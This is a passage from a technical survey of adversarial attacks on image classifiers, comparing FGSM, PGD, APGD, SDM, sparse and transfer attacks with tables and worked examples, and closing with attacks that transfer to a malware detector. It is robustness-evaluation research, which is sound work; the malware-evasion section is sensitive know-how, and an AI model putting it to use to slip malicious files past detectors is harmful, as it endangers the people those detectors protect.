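With budget and number of steps held equal, recomputing helped on all four tasks. The captioning scores had almost no room to fall further, so the two question-answering tasks are more informative, with gains of 5.2 and 2.0 points. Mei and colleagues found that further recalculations added little. Each task used only 500 samples, so the smaller gains may not be reliable.

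An outdated map might also explain part of $\ell_1$-APGD's lead over the guided attack, since $\ell_1$-APGD uses the current gradient at every step. But the two attacks differ in other ways too, and Shirian and Vadaei left recomputing the map for future work.

### Changing only a few pixels

The perturbation is most concentrated when the attacker may change only a few pixels, by any amount. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) picks pixels that lower the current class's score while raising the others. It needs the gradient of every class score and compares pixels in pairs, which becomes impractical for large images. *FastJSMA* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the full set of gradients with two combined ones and repeats the calculation for several candidate classes when necessary.

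They changed 8 of the 1,024 pixels in each CIFAR-10 image and attacked a ResNet-18.

| Attack | Success rate | Average $\ell_2$ size | Microseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 7.55% | 1.42 | 3 |
| FastJSMA | 43.98% | 1.53 | 339 |
| JSMA | 43.79% | 1.57 | 11,769 |
| Weighted JSMA | 51.56% | 1.29 | 8,641 |

FastJSMA performed as well as JSMA in about 3% of the running time. Weighted JSMA, which also takes the class probabilities into account, succeeded more often than FastJSMA and with a smaller $\ell_2$ perturbation, but took 25 times as long. On ImageNet, where both older attacks ran out of memory, FastJSMA succeeded on 54.89% of images by changing 196 pixels, compared with 2.97% when the pixels were chosen at random. Gao and colleagues give the proportion of changed pixels as about 0.78% on both datasets, but 196 pixels are 0.39% of a 224 × 224 image.

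Location seems to matter far more here than when the perturbation covers much of the image. On CIFAR-10, attacks on chosen pixels succeeded almost six times as often as attacks on random pixels. Attacks using Shirian and Vadaei's real map succeeded 1.4 times as often as those using a random map. Some of the sixfold difference may come from better colour changes, if the random control also chose its colours at random.

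Whether such a sparse attack is efficient depends on the norm. In Xu and colleagues' tests, FGSM fooled a different CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 on 82.6% of images with an $\ell_2$ size of 1.72, almost twice FastJSMA's success rate with only a slightly larger perturbation. FastJSMA is more efficient in $\ell_1$ terms. Its eight pixels contain 24 values, so its average $\ell_2$ size of 1.53 implies an average $\ell_1$ size of at most 7.5, while FGSM's is about 96. Allowing more pixels narrows the gap in success rate. FastJSMA's rate rose from 26.0% with two pixels to 69.5% with fifty, with diminishing returns after about 36.

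## Iterative attacks and what the extra computation gains

Unlike FGSM, an iterative attack takes a small step, computes a new gradient at the altered image, and repeats. This usually makes the model misclassify more images within the same perturbation budget.

### From FGSM to PGD

The basic iterative method (BIM), which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced alongside their ImageNet tests of FGSM, repeats FGSM with a step size α smaller than ε. PGD, which Madry and colleagues made the standard attack in 2017, usually adds a random starting point. Under a max-norm budget, PGD works as follows:

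1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every input value. BIM skips this and starts from the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the budget by clipping each value's total change to the range from −ε to ε, then clip the image to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Go back to step 2 until the attack has taken *K* steps.

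If *x* is the original image and $x^{(t)}$ the image after *t* steps, each update is

$$x^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(x + \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(x^{(t)} - x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)},y))\big)\Big).$$

Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of ε = 8/255, a pixel value that has already risen by 7/255 and takes another upward step of 2/255 ends up only 8/255 above its original value. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the projection instead shrinks the whole perturbation by a common factor if it exceeds the budget.

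An attacker can also restart PGD from several random points and count the image as fooled if any run succeeds. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) used 20 steps from each of three random starts, which takes 60 gradient evaluations per image. Madry and colleagues had found that runs from different starting points reached similarly high losses. They took this as evidence that PGD is close to the best possible attack that uses only gradients.

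### What a new gradient changes

In the earlier example of overshooting, the margin along the FGSM direction was 0.5 − 10*t* + 40*t*², and a full step of 0.25 jumped over the region where the label was wrong. The slope at *t* is −10 + 80*t*, so an iterative attack moves forward when *t* is below 0.125 and back when it is above. The table shows five steps at each of four step sizes.

| Step size | Positions after each step | Final margin | Final label |
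|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 | 0.1 | Correct |
| 0.05 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.10, 0.15 | −0.1 | Wrong |
| 0.10 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.10, 0.20, 0.10 | −0.1 | Wrong |
| 0.25 | 0.25, 0, 0.25, 0, 0.25 | 0.5 | Correct |

With the smallest step size, the attack would have succeeded after seven iterations. With the largest, it never succeeds, however long it runs. With a step size of 0.10, it succeeds after five iterations but would have failed after four or six, unless it kept the best image it had found instead of the last one.

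Trying several step sizes along the original gradient would also have solved this problem, with less computation. The greater advantage of a new gradient is that the attack can turn. Suppose that changing two input values by *a* and *b* gives a margin of

$$m(a,b) = 0.5 - 2a - b + 30ab,$$

and that neither can change by more than 0.2. At the start, raising either value lowers the margin, so FGSM raises both. But once *a* has risen past 0.033, raising *b* increases the margin. No step size in the FGSM direction brings the margin below about 0.43, and the full step of 0.2 raises it to 1.1. An iterative attack with steps of 0.05 changes course after its first step.

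| Step | *a* | *b* | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.425 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.4 |

### Cost and step size

*K* steps take about *K* times as much computation as FGSM because each needs its own gradient evaluation. An attacker can run several restarts in parallel but not the steps of one run, since each gradient depends on the image that the previous step produced. In *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, Hou, Gao and Liu (2025) estimate that 20 to 100 steps take roughly 40 to 200 times as much computation as classifying the image once. This estimate treats a backward pass as equal to a forward one.

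Measured times follow this rule only loosely. *SA-FGSM* (Benchaira and Cherif, 2026) reports that, on a ResNet-18, FGSM takes 5.5 milliseconds per image, ten steps of PGD take 31 and a hundred take 291. Ten steps of PGD take less than ten times as long as FGSM, probably because part of FGSM's time is fixed overhead.

The number of steps *K* and the step size α together determine whether an attack can reach the edge of the perturbation budget ε. An attack that starts from the original image needs *K*α to be at least ε, and one that starts from a random point may need up to 2ε to cross from one edge to the other. When ε is 8/255, ten steps of 2/255 allow a total movement of 20/255, enough to cross the full range of 16/255.

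A fixed step size also limits precision. If an attack starts from the original image and takes steps of 2/255, the change in each value is limited to nine levels, from −8/255 to 8/255, unless the value is clipped at 0 or 1. Taking more steps only moves values among these levels.

### One step and many on the same model

On undefended networks, PGD often succeeds on every image. Xu and colleagues reported success rates on CIFAR-10 of 83% for FGSM and 100% for ten-step PGD, both with ε = 8/255. Durgule attacked a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of 28 × 28 greyscale clothing images. The network correctly classified 91.6% of the 10,000 test images before the attack and none after PGD with ε = 0.1.

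After the first update in a separate run with one random start, the undefended network misclassified most of the images it had originally classified correctly. That update moved each value by only a quarter of ε. The figures don't include predictions from before the update, so the random start alone may have caused some of the errors.

The results differ for adversarially trained models, which learn from attacked images as well as or instead of ordinary ones. Benchaira and Cherif ran standard attacks on four of these models with a perturbation size of 8/255. WRN-28-10 is a large convolutional network. The success rates are calculated over all images.

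| Dataset and model | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | APGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 35.5% | 39.2% | 40.2% | 40.2% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 30.9% | 34.6% | 35.1% | 35.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 67.7% | 69.3% | 69.0% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 62.8% | 64.6% | 64.9% | 65.2% |

Using ten gradient evaluations instead of one raises the error rate by 1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, and another ninety evaluations raise it by at most one more point. On CIFAR-100, many of the errors occur even without an attack. Another study reports 62.4% clean accuracy for what appears to be the same WRN-28-10, so FGSM causes only about 25 points of its 62.8% error rate and ten-step PGD causes about 27 points of its own.

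FGSM comes this close to PGD because adversarial training tends to make the loss smoother near each image, so one gradient stays accurate over a longer distance. The small gap therefore does not show that FGSM is nearly as strong as PGD in general.

### Where extra steps stop helping

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) give figures for a wider range of step counts in *SDM*. SDM is a version of PGD that switches between loss functions as it runs. They tested it at a perturbation size of 8/255 on models trained against ten-step PGD.

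| Dataset and model | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 56.87% | 58.34% | 58.65% | 58.79% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 58.37% | 59.94% | 60.19% | 60.31% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 79.17% | 80.40% | 80.57% | 80.63% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 79.89% | 81.24% | 81.41% | 81.47% |

Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 20 raises the success rate by 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points, while increasing it from 50 to 500 adds at most 0.14 points, or 14 images out of 10,000.

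Perturbation size affects the success rate much more than computation does. On the first model in the table, raising ε from 8/255 to 12/255 increased SDM's success rate from 58.79% to 80.16% with the number of steps held at 500. If the rate rises evenly between those two values of ε, using fifty times the computation (500 steps instead of 10) gains about as much as raising ε from 8/255 to 8.4/255. A comparison between two attacks on a robust model can therefore be valid even if they use very different amounts of computation, but not if their perturbation sizes differ by even 1/255.

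The plateau occurs partly because later steps change little inside the network. Hou and colleagues measured how much each layer's input changed from one step to the next. In the second-to-last layer of an undefended ResNet-18, the change fell from 47% to about 10% within five steps. In an adversarially trained one, it fell from 9% to less than 1%. Gradients in the undefended network settled less evenly, soon changing by only about 2% per step near the input but still by 64% to 77% near the output.

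Durgule also found that the average loss flattened before the twentieth step. He asked whether the path of an attack reveals how robust a model is, and compared two adversarially trained networks over 3,000 correctly classified images each.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

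The two models had similar loss curves, with final averages only 0.052 apart. Durgule concludes that the loss during an attack is a poor guide to robustness, since the models' robust accuracy differs by 60 points. But he recorded the curves at ε = 0.1, and the 60-point difference is at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1 the robust accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so one would expect similar curves.

His measurements of gradient direction are more informative. The cosine between successive gradients at the first step averaged 0.76 for the model trained at 0.1 and only 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2, although the second was at least as robust at both budgets. A model can therefore be genuinely robust even if its gradient turns quickly, but the quick turning is a reason to recompute the gradient when testing it.

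### Adaptive steps and combined attacks

Croce and Hein introduced APGD in 2020 so that users would not have to choose a step size. It starts with a large step and checks at intervals whether the loss is still improving. If it isn't, APGD halves the step and resumes from the best point so far. On the curved path above, an attack with a step of 0.25 would alternate between 0 and 0.25. Halving the step to 0.125 would then take it straight to the lowest margin.

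APGD's adaptive step size reduces the need for tuning more than it raises the success rate. In Benchaira and Cherif's tests, APGD and PGD results differ by at most 0.3 points when each runs for 100 steps. Liu and colleagues found a slightly larger gap on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-34, with 57.28% for APGD and 56.55% for PGD after 500 steps. But APGD divided those steps among ten restarts while PGD used a single run, so some of the gain may come from the restarts.

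AutoAttack, also by Croce and Hein, combines two versions of APGD with the minimum-norm attack FAB and with Square Attack, which tries random changes to square patches and uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Using different kinds of attack guards against gradient masking, where a model's gradients fail to lead an attack to nearby adversarial examples.

This protection takes a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues needed 112 hours to run AutoAttack on Swin-L, a large ImageNet model, and its success rate was 70.52%. Running 100 steps of SDM on the same model took 3.1 hours, with a success rate of 70.31%.

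Researchers do not accept FGSM results alone as evidence of robustness, because a failed attack shows only that one search found no adversarial example. A model that behaved like the two-input example would look completely robust to FGSM at every step size, yet four small steps would fool it. FGSM overestimates robustness even where the gradient is reliable. The CIFAR-100 WRN-28-10 has 37.2% accuracy under FGSM, but what appears to be the same model has only 32.1% under a targeted version of APGD.

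A weak attack can also favour one defence over another. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests on ResNet-34, a training method called MART appeared 8.1 points more robust than ordinary adversarial training under PGD, but only 4.4 points more robust under SDM. Both attacks used 500 steps, so using many steps does not prevent this problem.

### Changing the loss instead of adding steps

PGD usually maximises the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability of the correct class. An attack succeeds when some wrong class becomes more probable than the correct one, which isn't quite the same goal. Liu and colleagues give an example with two perturbed versions of one image:

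| Version | Probability of correct class | Highest wrong class | Cross-entropy loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30.25% | 20.24% | 1.196 | Correct |
| Second | 34.74% | 57.45% | 1.057 | Wrong |

The first version has the higher loss but doesn't fool the model, because the remaining probability is spread over many classes. On a robust ResNet-18, Liu and colleagues found 190 CIFAR-10 images on which PGD failed but an attack based on the gap between logits succeeded. PGD's failed images had a higher average loss than the other attack's successful ones. Running PGD for more steps with the same loss would not reliably fix this, since it was already optimising that loss well.

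Another problem with cross-entropy is that it depends on the scale of the logits. If a model multiplies all its logits by a large number, its predictions stay the same, but the probability of the correct class can approach 100% so closely that the gradient rounds to zero. The difference of logits ratio (DLR), which Croce and Hein designed for APGD, avoids this:

$$L_{\text{DLR}} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} .$$

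Here $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class and $z_{(k)}$ is the *k*-th largest logit. For logits of 5, 4 and 1, with the first class correct, the ratio is −1/4. Multiplying all three logits by ten leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio is positive exactly when the model is wrong.

SDM uses several objectives in turn. Its first stage lowers the probability of the correct class, $P_y$. In each later stage *n*, for an image that the model still classifies correctly, the loss is essentially

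$$\frac{P_w - P_y}{P_w - P_{(n)}},$$

where $P_w$ is the highest probability of any wrong class and $P_{(n)}$ is the *n*-th largest probability overall. The numerator is negative, so the attack can raise the ratio by closing the gap or by lowering $P_{(n)}$. If the three largest probabilities are 0.40 (the correct class), 0.30 and 0.20, the stage-three ratio is −0.10/0.10 = −1. Moving 0.05 from the third class to the second raises it to −0.05/0.20 = −0.25. Stages three to five therefore try to gather the scattered probability in the leading wrong class.

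While the model classifies the input correctly, the second stage of SDM simply maximises the gap $P_w - P_y$. In this case $P_{(2)}$ equals $P_w$, so only a tiny constant remains in the formula's denominator. Under a max-norm budget, SDM uses only the sign of the gradient, so the constant has no effect.

Each cycle has five stages, and a 500-step attack runs four cycles with 25 steps per stage. In *Sequential Difference Maximization*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared SDM with other attacks on a WRN-28-10 model, using CIFAR-10 and a perturbation size of 8/255. Each row of the table is a different kind of adversarial training, four in all, and every attack except AutoAttack had 1,000 steps. C&W is the Carlini–Wagner attack.

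| Defence | PGD | C&W | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | SDM | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 49.15% | 52.62% | 49.61% | 52.86% | 53.30% | 53.02% |
| MART | 45.91% | 48.16% | 46.81% | 50.36% | 52.35% | 52.16% |
| HAT | 46.47% | 46.96% | 47.04% | 47.08% | 47.94% | 47.23% |
| LOAT | 45.31% | 47.67% | 46.13% | 47.71% | 48.72% | 48.41% |

Replacing cross-entropy with DLR in the same algorithm adds more than three points on TRADES and MART. SDM adds another 0.4 to 2.0 points over DLR. Most of SDM's lead over PGD on TRADES therefore comes from using a better loss than cross-entropy, not from its sequence of stages, although the stages seem to matter more on MART and HAT.

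The 2026 version reports a more modest result against AutoAttack. Across eight combinations of defence and dataset with ResNet-34, SDM's average success rate was about a quarter of a percentage point lower than AutoAttack's, using 15% to 20% of the computation. On CIFAR-10, APGD's success rate was 0.1 to 0.4 points higher than SDM's at 16/255, 20/255 and 24/255, which contradicts Liu and colleagues' claim that SDM had the highest success rate at every perturbation budget.

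These comparisons hold perturbation size and computation nearly equal, since all the attacks have the same budget and an SDM step takes only slightly longer than a PGD step. The comparisons at low step counts are less fair to APGD, because Liu and colleagues divided its steps among five restarts. With ten steps in total, each run had only two steps to adapt its step size. Liu and colleagues also chose SDM's schedule using the same datasets and some of the same defences as the final tests. That probably had little effect above 20 steps, where results for the schedules they tried differed by only a few hundredths of a point on some models.

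Al-Najjar and Jelasity took a simpler approach in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*. They used cross-entropy only to initialise APGD and DLR for the rest of the attack. The initialisation computes an averaged gradient before the main loop, so the change seems to affect little more than the first step. A second version, A+, also spends a few early steps pushing the image away from the class that currently ranks tenth, until the tenth-ranked class stops changing for most images.

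They compared these attacks with targeted APGD, which tries several wrong classes in turn. All ran for 100 steps at 8/255 on adversarially trained WRN-28-10 models. The figures are robust accuracy, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | DLR | A+ | Targeted | Seconds, A+ | Seconds, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.28% | 68.23% | 67.44% | 67.29% | 275 | 1,938 |
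| CIFAR-100 | 44.06% | 39.59% | 38.94% | 38.81% | 215 | 1,241 |
| SVHN | 68.27% | 66.21% | 64.72% | 64.02% | 742 | 4,965 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 37.43% | 32.52% | 31.40% | 31.28% | 648 | 3,294 |

Switching from cross-entropy to DLR takes almost no extra computation and lowers robust accuracy by two to five points, more than the gain from replacing FGSM with 100-step PGD on some of Benchaira and Cherif's models. A+ closes between 68% and 90% of the remaining gap to the targeted attack, in a fifth to a seventh of that attack's time. Reversing the order, with DLR first and cross-entropy second, gave much weaker results than either version.

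Al-Najjar and Jelasity suggest using their versions in AutoAttack. The benefit would be small, because the targeted attack already succeeds on nearly all the same images. When they combined each untargeted attack with the targeted one on the CIFAR-10 model above, robust accuracy was 67.27% with DLR and 67.25% with A+. On one CIFAR-100 model, the combination with ordinary DLR was slightly stronger. A+ is mainly useful as a substitute for the targeted attack when computing time is short.

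### Reusing earlier calculations

Spiking-PGD, an attack by Hou and colleagues, reuses a layer's earlier output when the layer's input has barely changed since the previous step. It recomputes the output only if the relative change reaches a threshold ρ. A higher threshold saves more computation but makes the gradient less accurate.

When the attack reuses a layer's stored output, the software treats that output as a constant, so no gradient flows back through the layer to the image. Hou and colleagues fix this by taking the gradient at the stored output and passing it back through the layer's weights, as if the layer had just run. Without this correction, the attack was substantially weaker when it reused many layers.

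Experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet compared Spiking-PGD with BIM, PGD and an iterative attack with momentum. The reference amount of computation was 20 full steps. The baselines reduced computation by taking fewer steps, and Spiking-PGD did so by reusing outputs. Spiking-PGD lowered accuracy more than the baselines at every level of computation tested, with the largest advantage at low levels.

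However, the computation reported for Spiking-PGD is the share of full operations it performed, not its running time. The correction still has to pass a gradient through every reused layer, so reuse mainly saves work in the forward pass. If the two passes take equal computation and a 20-step attack reuses half of its forward calculations, it still does 75% of the full work, which is equivalent to 15 ordinary steps rather than 10. If the published percentages leave out the backward work, the comparison favours Spiking-PGD, most of all when the computing budget is small. Comparing the attacks by running time would show how much of the advantage remains.

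In one setting, Spiking-PGD reached 47.5% robust accuracy with a listed 44% of the computation of ordinary PGD training, which reached 48.8%. Hou and colleagues cite this setting to support their claim that Spiking-PGD nearly matches ordinary adversarial training with less than 30% of the computation. The setting that used 28% reached only 43.7%.

### Simulated annealing before a gradient step

SA-FGSM replaces most of the gradients with random search. Simulated annealing proposes a random change to the current perturbation and accepts it if it improves the objective. It sometimes accepts a worse change to escape poor local solutions, with a probability that falls as the search goes on. After 20 to 81 proposals, SA-FGSM computes one gradient at the best perturbation, adds a full step of ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clips the result to the budget.

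Benchaira and Cherif report an average success rate of 83.6% for four versions of SA-FGSM, compared with 51.9% for their baselines. The attacks had the same max-norm budget of 8/255 but not the same amount of computation. As published, the algorithm evaluates both the current and the proposed image at every iteration, which gives these totals:

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
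| FGSM | 1 | 1 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 10 | 10 |
| SA-FGSM, fast version | 42 | 1 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 100 |
| SA-FGSM, standard version | 102 | 1 |
| SA-FGSM, thorough version | 164 | 1 |

The fast version makes about twice as many passes as ten-step PGD and a fifth as many as hundred-step PGD. Comparing it with PGD at about 21 steps would match the number of passes but hardly change the result, because PGD's success rate was nearly the same at 10 and 100 steps, and the fast version led the best baseline on each model by 24 to 51 points. The published running times also leave the cost unclear, because one table gives the fast version an average of 139 milliseconds and another gives 48 to 79 milliseconds on the four models.

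The success rates are hard to believe. The fast version supposedly fools the CIFAR-100 WRN-28-10 on 95.6% of images, but Al-Najjar and Jelasity's targeted APGD, with five restarts, produces an error rate of only 67.9% on what appears to be the same model at the same budget. To reach 95.6%, a few dozen random proposals and one gradient would have to find adversarial examples that a much more computationally intensive attack missed on more than a quarter of the test set.

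The published algorithm suggests the opposite. It searches for the perturbation with the highest "energy", defined as minus the cross-entropy loss, so it favours images the model classifies correctly with more confidence. Elsewhere, Benchaira and Cherif describe the search as minimising the energy, which would make sense for an attack. It is unclear which version their code used.

Even with the right sign, the last step removes much of what the search found. Before that step, every value is within ε of the original, so adding a full step of ε and clipping leaves each value either at its original or moved in the direction of the final gradient's sign. If the search had left each value at +ε or −ε at random, half the values would end at the full ε and the other half would return to their originals. On a model that is nearly linear within the budget, that perturbation would have about half of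 FGSM's effect.

This also explains the smaller perturbations, which Benchaira and Cherif present as a sign of a more efficient search. Changing a random half of the values by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ size of about 1.23, and changing all of them gives 1.74. SA-FGSM's listed averages are in between, from 1.32 to 1.42.

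## Attacks computed on one model and used on another

An attacker who can't compute gradients on the target model can compute a perturbation on a different model, the surrogate, and give the altered image to the target. If the image fools both models, the attack has transferred. Extra steps usually help against the surrogate, but they can make transfer less likely.

The usual explanation is that attacks with many small steps overfit to the surrogate model. Models trained for the same task may respond similarly to some broad directions of change but differ in the finer bends of their decision boundaries. A single coarse step relies mostly on the broad direction, while many small steps may exploit bends that only the surrogate has.

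The earlier two-input example shows how this could happen. The surrogate's margin was 0.5 − 2*a* − *b* + 30*ab*. If the target has the same slopes at the original image but no bend, its margin is 0.5 − 2*a* − *b*.

| Attack | *a* | *b* | Surrogate's margin | Target's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, full step | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Four small steps | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

FGSM fools only the target, and the iterative attack fools only the surrogate. If the target had the same bend as the surrogate, the iterative attack would fool both models and FGSM would fool neither. Overfitting is therefore a hypothesis about how much real models differ, and much of the evidence for it could also be explained by iterative attacks often making smaller changes to the input.

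### One step and many steps on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, computed attacks on each of four Inception networks and tested them on the other three. They used 1,000 ImageNet images and a max-norm budget of 16/255. BIM took 20 steps, as did a targeted version that aimed at the class to which the surrogate assigned the lowest probability. The table gives averages over the networks.

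| Attack | Error rate on the surrogate | Error rate on other networks | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 66% | 51% | 54% |
| BIM | 76% | 46% | 39% |
| BIM, least likely class | 99–100% | 31% | 12% |

The attacks that did best on the surrogate did worst on the other networks. The error rates cover all 1,000 images. The transfer rate covers only the images that the surrogate classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. It is the share of these that the other network also got wrong.

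The transfer rate exaggerates FGSM's lead over BIM. FGSM fooled the surrogate on fewer images than BIM did, and those images were probably the easiest to make any network misclassify. Over all images, FGSM's lead was between 1 and 10 percentage points, depending on the pair of networks, and averaged about 5. The lead was larger (26% for FGSM, 17% for BIM) when an image counted as wrong only if the correct class was missing from the network's top five.

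Kurakin and colleagues suggested overfitting as a possible explanation but did not investigate it. Results from the least-likely-class attack are weak evidence for it, because that attack differs from FGSM in both its goal and its number of steps.

### Momentum

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, introduced MI-FGSM, which follows a running total of gradients instead of the latest one:

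$$g^{(t+1)} = \mu\,g^{(t)} + \frac{\nabla_x L(x^{(t)},y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x^{(t)},y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{(t+1)} = x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(g^{(t+1)}\big).$$

The total starts at zero, and μ controls how quickly earlier gradients fade. Dividing by the $\ell_1$ norm stops steps with large gradients from dominating the total. With μ = 0, this is the plain iterative attack. Dong and colleagues used μ = 1, which keeps every past gradient at full weight, because transfer was best near that value. They set α to ε/*T* for *T* steps, so the perturbation can't exceed ε. Each step still takes one gradient evaluation.

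Suppose the scaled gradient entries for one input value over four steps are 5, −2, 4 and −1, in arbitrary units. The plain attack moves the value up, down, up and down, which returns it to where it started. MI-FGSM uses the running totals 5, 3, 7 and 6, which are all positive, so it moves the value up four times.

Dong and colleagues computed attacks on four ordinary ImageNet networks and tested them on those four and on three adversarially trained ones. All seven networks had classified the 1,000 original images correctly. The $\ell_2$ budget equalled the $\ell_2$ norm of a 16/255 change to every pixel value.

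| Budget | Tested on | One step | Ten steps | Ten steps with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max norm | The surrogate | 65.4% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Max norm | Other ordinary networks | 28.6% | 24.2% | 52.4% |
| Max norm | Adversarially trained networks | 10.6% | 7.0% | 17.0% |
| $\ell_2$ | The surrogate | 68.7% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| $\ell_2$ | Other ordinary networks | 42.5% | 42.3% | 68.5% |
| $\ell_2$ | Adversarially trained networks | 33.3% | 21.9% | 50.7% |

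Adding momentum to the plain attack more than doubled its success rate on other networks under the max-norm budget, without lowering it on the surrogate. A team using momentum won both attack tracks of a 2017 contest, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018).

Later work supports the general pattern but suggests that momentum only partly solves the problem. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reports that the plain iterative attack transferred worst among the gradient attacks it compared. It also reports that several newer attacks did not beat an older one, which it takes as a sign of unfair comparisons. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) reports overfitting in both MI-FGSM and the plain attack.

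### The effect of perturbation size

These attacks changed the image by different amounts under the same budget. FGSM uses the full 16/255, but ten steps of 1.6/255 add up to that only if they all go in the same direction. A pixel that moves up seven times and down three times changes by only 6.4/255.

Zhu, Ren and colleagues, in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Gradient Relevance Attack*, measured an average change between 10/255 and 11/255 for each of MI-FGSM and four related attacks with the same budget and number of steps. That implies an $\ell_2$ size about 63% to 83% of FGSM's.

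Perturbation size matters more for transfer to another model than for success on the surrogate. When Kurakin and colleagues doubled the perturbation size ε from 8/255 to 16/255, the number of images that fooled the surrogate rose by less than 1%, but the number that also fooled a second network rose by more than 20%.

MI-FGSM makes smaller changes than FGSM, so perturbation size can't explain why it transfers better. Size could explain part of its lead over the plain iterative attack, whose steps cancel more often and so add up to a smaller change. Dong and colleagues confirmed that successive steps agree less without momentum, and they mention MI-FGSM's larger $\ell_2$ size as a possible reason it transfers better than the plain iterative attack.

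The same problem affects their main evidence for overfitting. As they increased the number of steps from one to ten, the plain attack's success on other networks gradually fell. But they also made each step smaller to stay within the budget, so the steps had more chances to cancel each other out and the total perturbation probably shrank.

The $\ell_2$ results only partly separate the two explanations. The one-step and ten-step attacks tied on ordinary networks, which suggests that FGSM's lead there depended on the max-norm comparison, but the one-step attack still led by 11 points on adversarially trained networks. The ten-step attack may have made smaller changes here too, because its steps reach the full $\ell_2$ budget only if they all point the same way. The $\ell_2$ attacks also follow the gradient instead of its sign, so they differ from the max-norm attacks in more than perturbation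 size.

### Several surrogates

Attacking several surrogates at once gives better evidence on whether many small steps exploit bends that only one network has. If they do, a perturbation that must work on three networks should depend less on those bends, and the iterative attacks should benefit most. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of three ordinary networks, attacked the combination and tested the result on a fourth. All the attacks in the table limited the max norm of the perturbation to 16/255.

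| Attack | Surrogates | Gradient evaluations | Success on other ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 28.6% |
| FGSM | 3 | 3 | 40.1% |
| Ten steps | 1 | 10 | 24.2% |
| Ten steps | 3 | 30 | 57.8% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 1 | 10 | 52.4% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 3 | 30 | 78.8% |

Adding two surrogates raised FGSM's success rate by about 11 points and the plain ten-step attack's by about 34, which moved the ten-step attack from 4 points behind FGSM to 18 points ahead. This is the result we would expect from overfitting. Perturbation size may also contribute, because averaging three networks could make successive steps agree more often, and Dong and colleagues did not report the final perturbation sizes.

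### A malware detector

Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, found that FGSM also transferred better than PGD between two very different kinds of model, from a small neural network to a random forest. The forest combines the votes of many decision trees to classify program files as malicious or harmless. Its output changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. They therefore trained the network on the forest's labels and computed the attacks on the network.

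The input was a list of 30 measurements of each file, such as its size and the number of sections it contains, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. A budget of 0.15 therefore allows each measurement to change by up to 0.15 standard deviations. PGD took ten steps. The last column below gives an estimate of FGSM's success at PGD's $\ell_2$ size, interpolated from the published FGSM results, assuming that FGSM changes every measurement by the full ε.

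| ε | FGSM | PGD | PGD's $\ell_2$ size, FGSM = 1 | FGSM at PGD's $\ell_2$ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 32.1% | 27.8% | 0.793 | 30.3% |
| 0.10 | 45.4% | 36.2% | 0.782 | 39.7% |
| 0.15 | 52.9% | 43.7% | 0.775 | 47.8% |
| 0.20 | 52.7% | 45.2% | 0.770 | 52.9% |

Alevcan and colleagues report that PGD's perturbations were about 21% smaller than FGSM's on average. Over the eight budgets they tested, from 0.01 to 0.20, FGSM led by an average of 5.9 points, and matching the perturbations' $\ell_2$ size removes about half of that lead.

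The best success rates were 52.89% for FGSM at ε = 0.15 and 45.19% for PGD at ε = 0.20. Perturbation size does not explain this gap, because the two perturbations have almost the same $\ell_2$ size. PGD's at 0.20 is as large as FGSM's would be at 0.154. However, PGD's success rate was still rising at the largest budget, so it may not have peaked.

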